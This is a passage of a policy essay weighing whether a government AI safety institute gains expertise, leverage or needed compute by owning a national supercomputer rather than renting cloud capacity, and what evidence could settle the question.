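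AISI also may not need a national machine to do good research. At £3.13 per GPU-hour, training the 72 models in the poisoning study would have cost about £560,000, less than 1 per cent of AISI's yearly budget. AISI could have rented that much compute from a commercial cloud. Testers also do not need a supercomputer to get access to closed models. METR, a private evaluation group, has an access agreement with Anthropic to investigate incidents in its cyber tests.

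Owning a supercomputer probably does build a government's expertise, as supporters argue, but gives it little leverage over frontier companies, as sceptics argue. Ownership adds most where renting would be risky, such as when handling patients' records, studying classified threats or responding to an emergency when cloud providers have no spare capacity. It also gives the state real influence over the start-ups and universities that depend on its computing time.

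Better evidence could change this judgement. If companies consistently gave AISI deeper access than equally skilled testers without a national machine, that would suggest that public compute helps in negotiations. AISI could publish how often companies refuse its requests and whether they change a model after its tests. Developers could repeat the small-model experiments on their largest systems. If the results held, governments could learn a good deal about frontier AI from a modest public machine. If they usually failed, as O'Brien and colleagues' method did when the model size changed, governments would need either much larger machines or a legal right to test the companies' own models.
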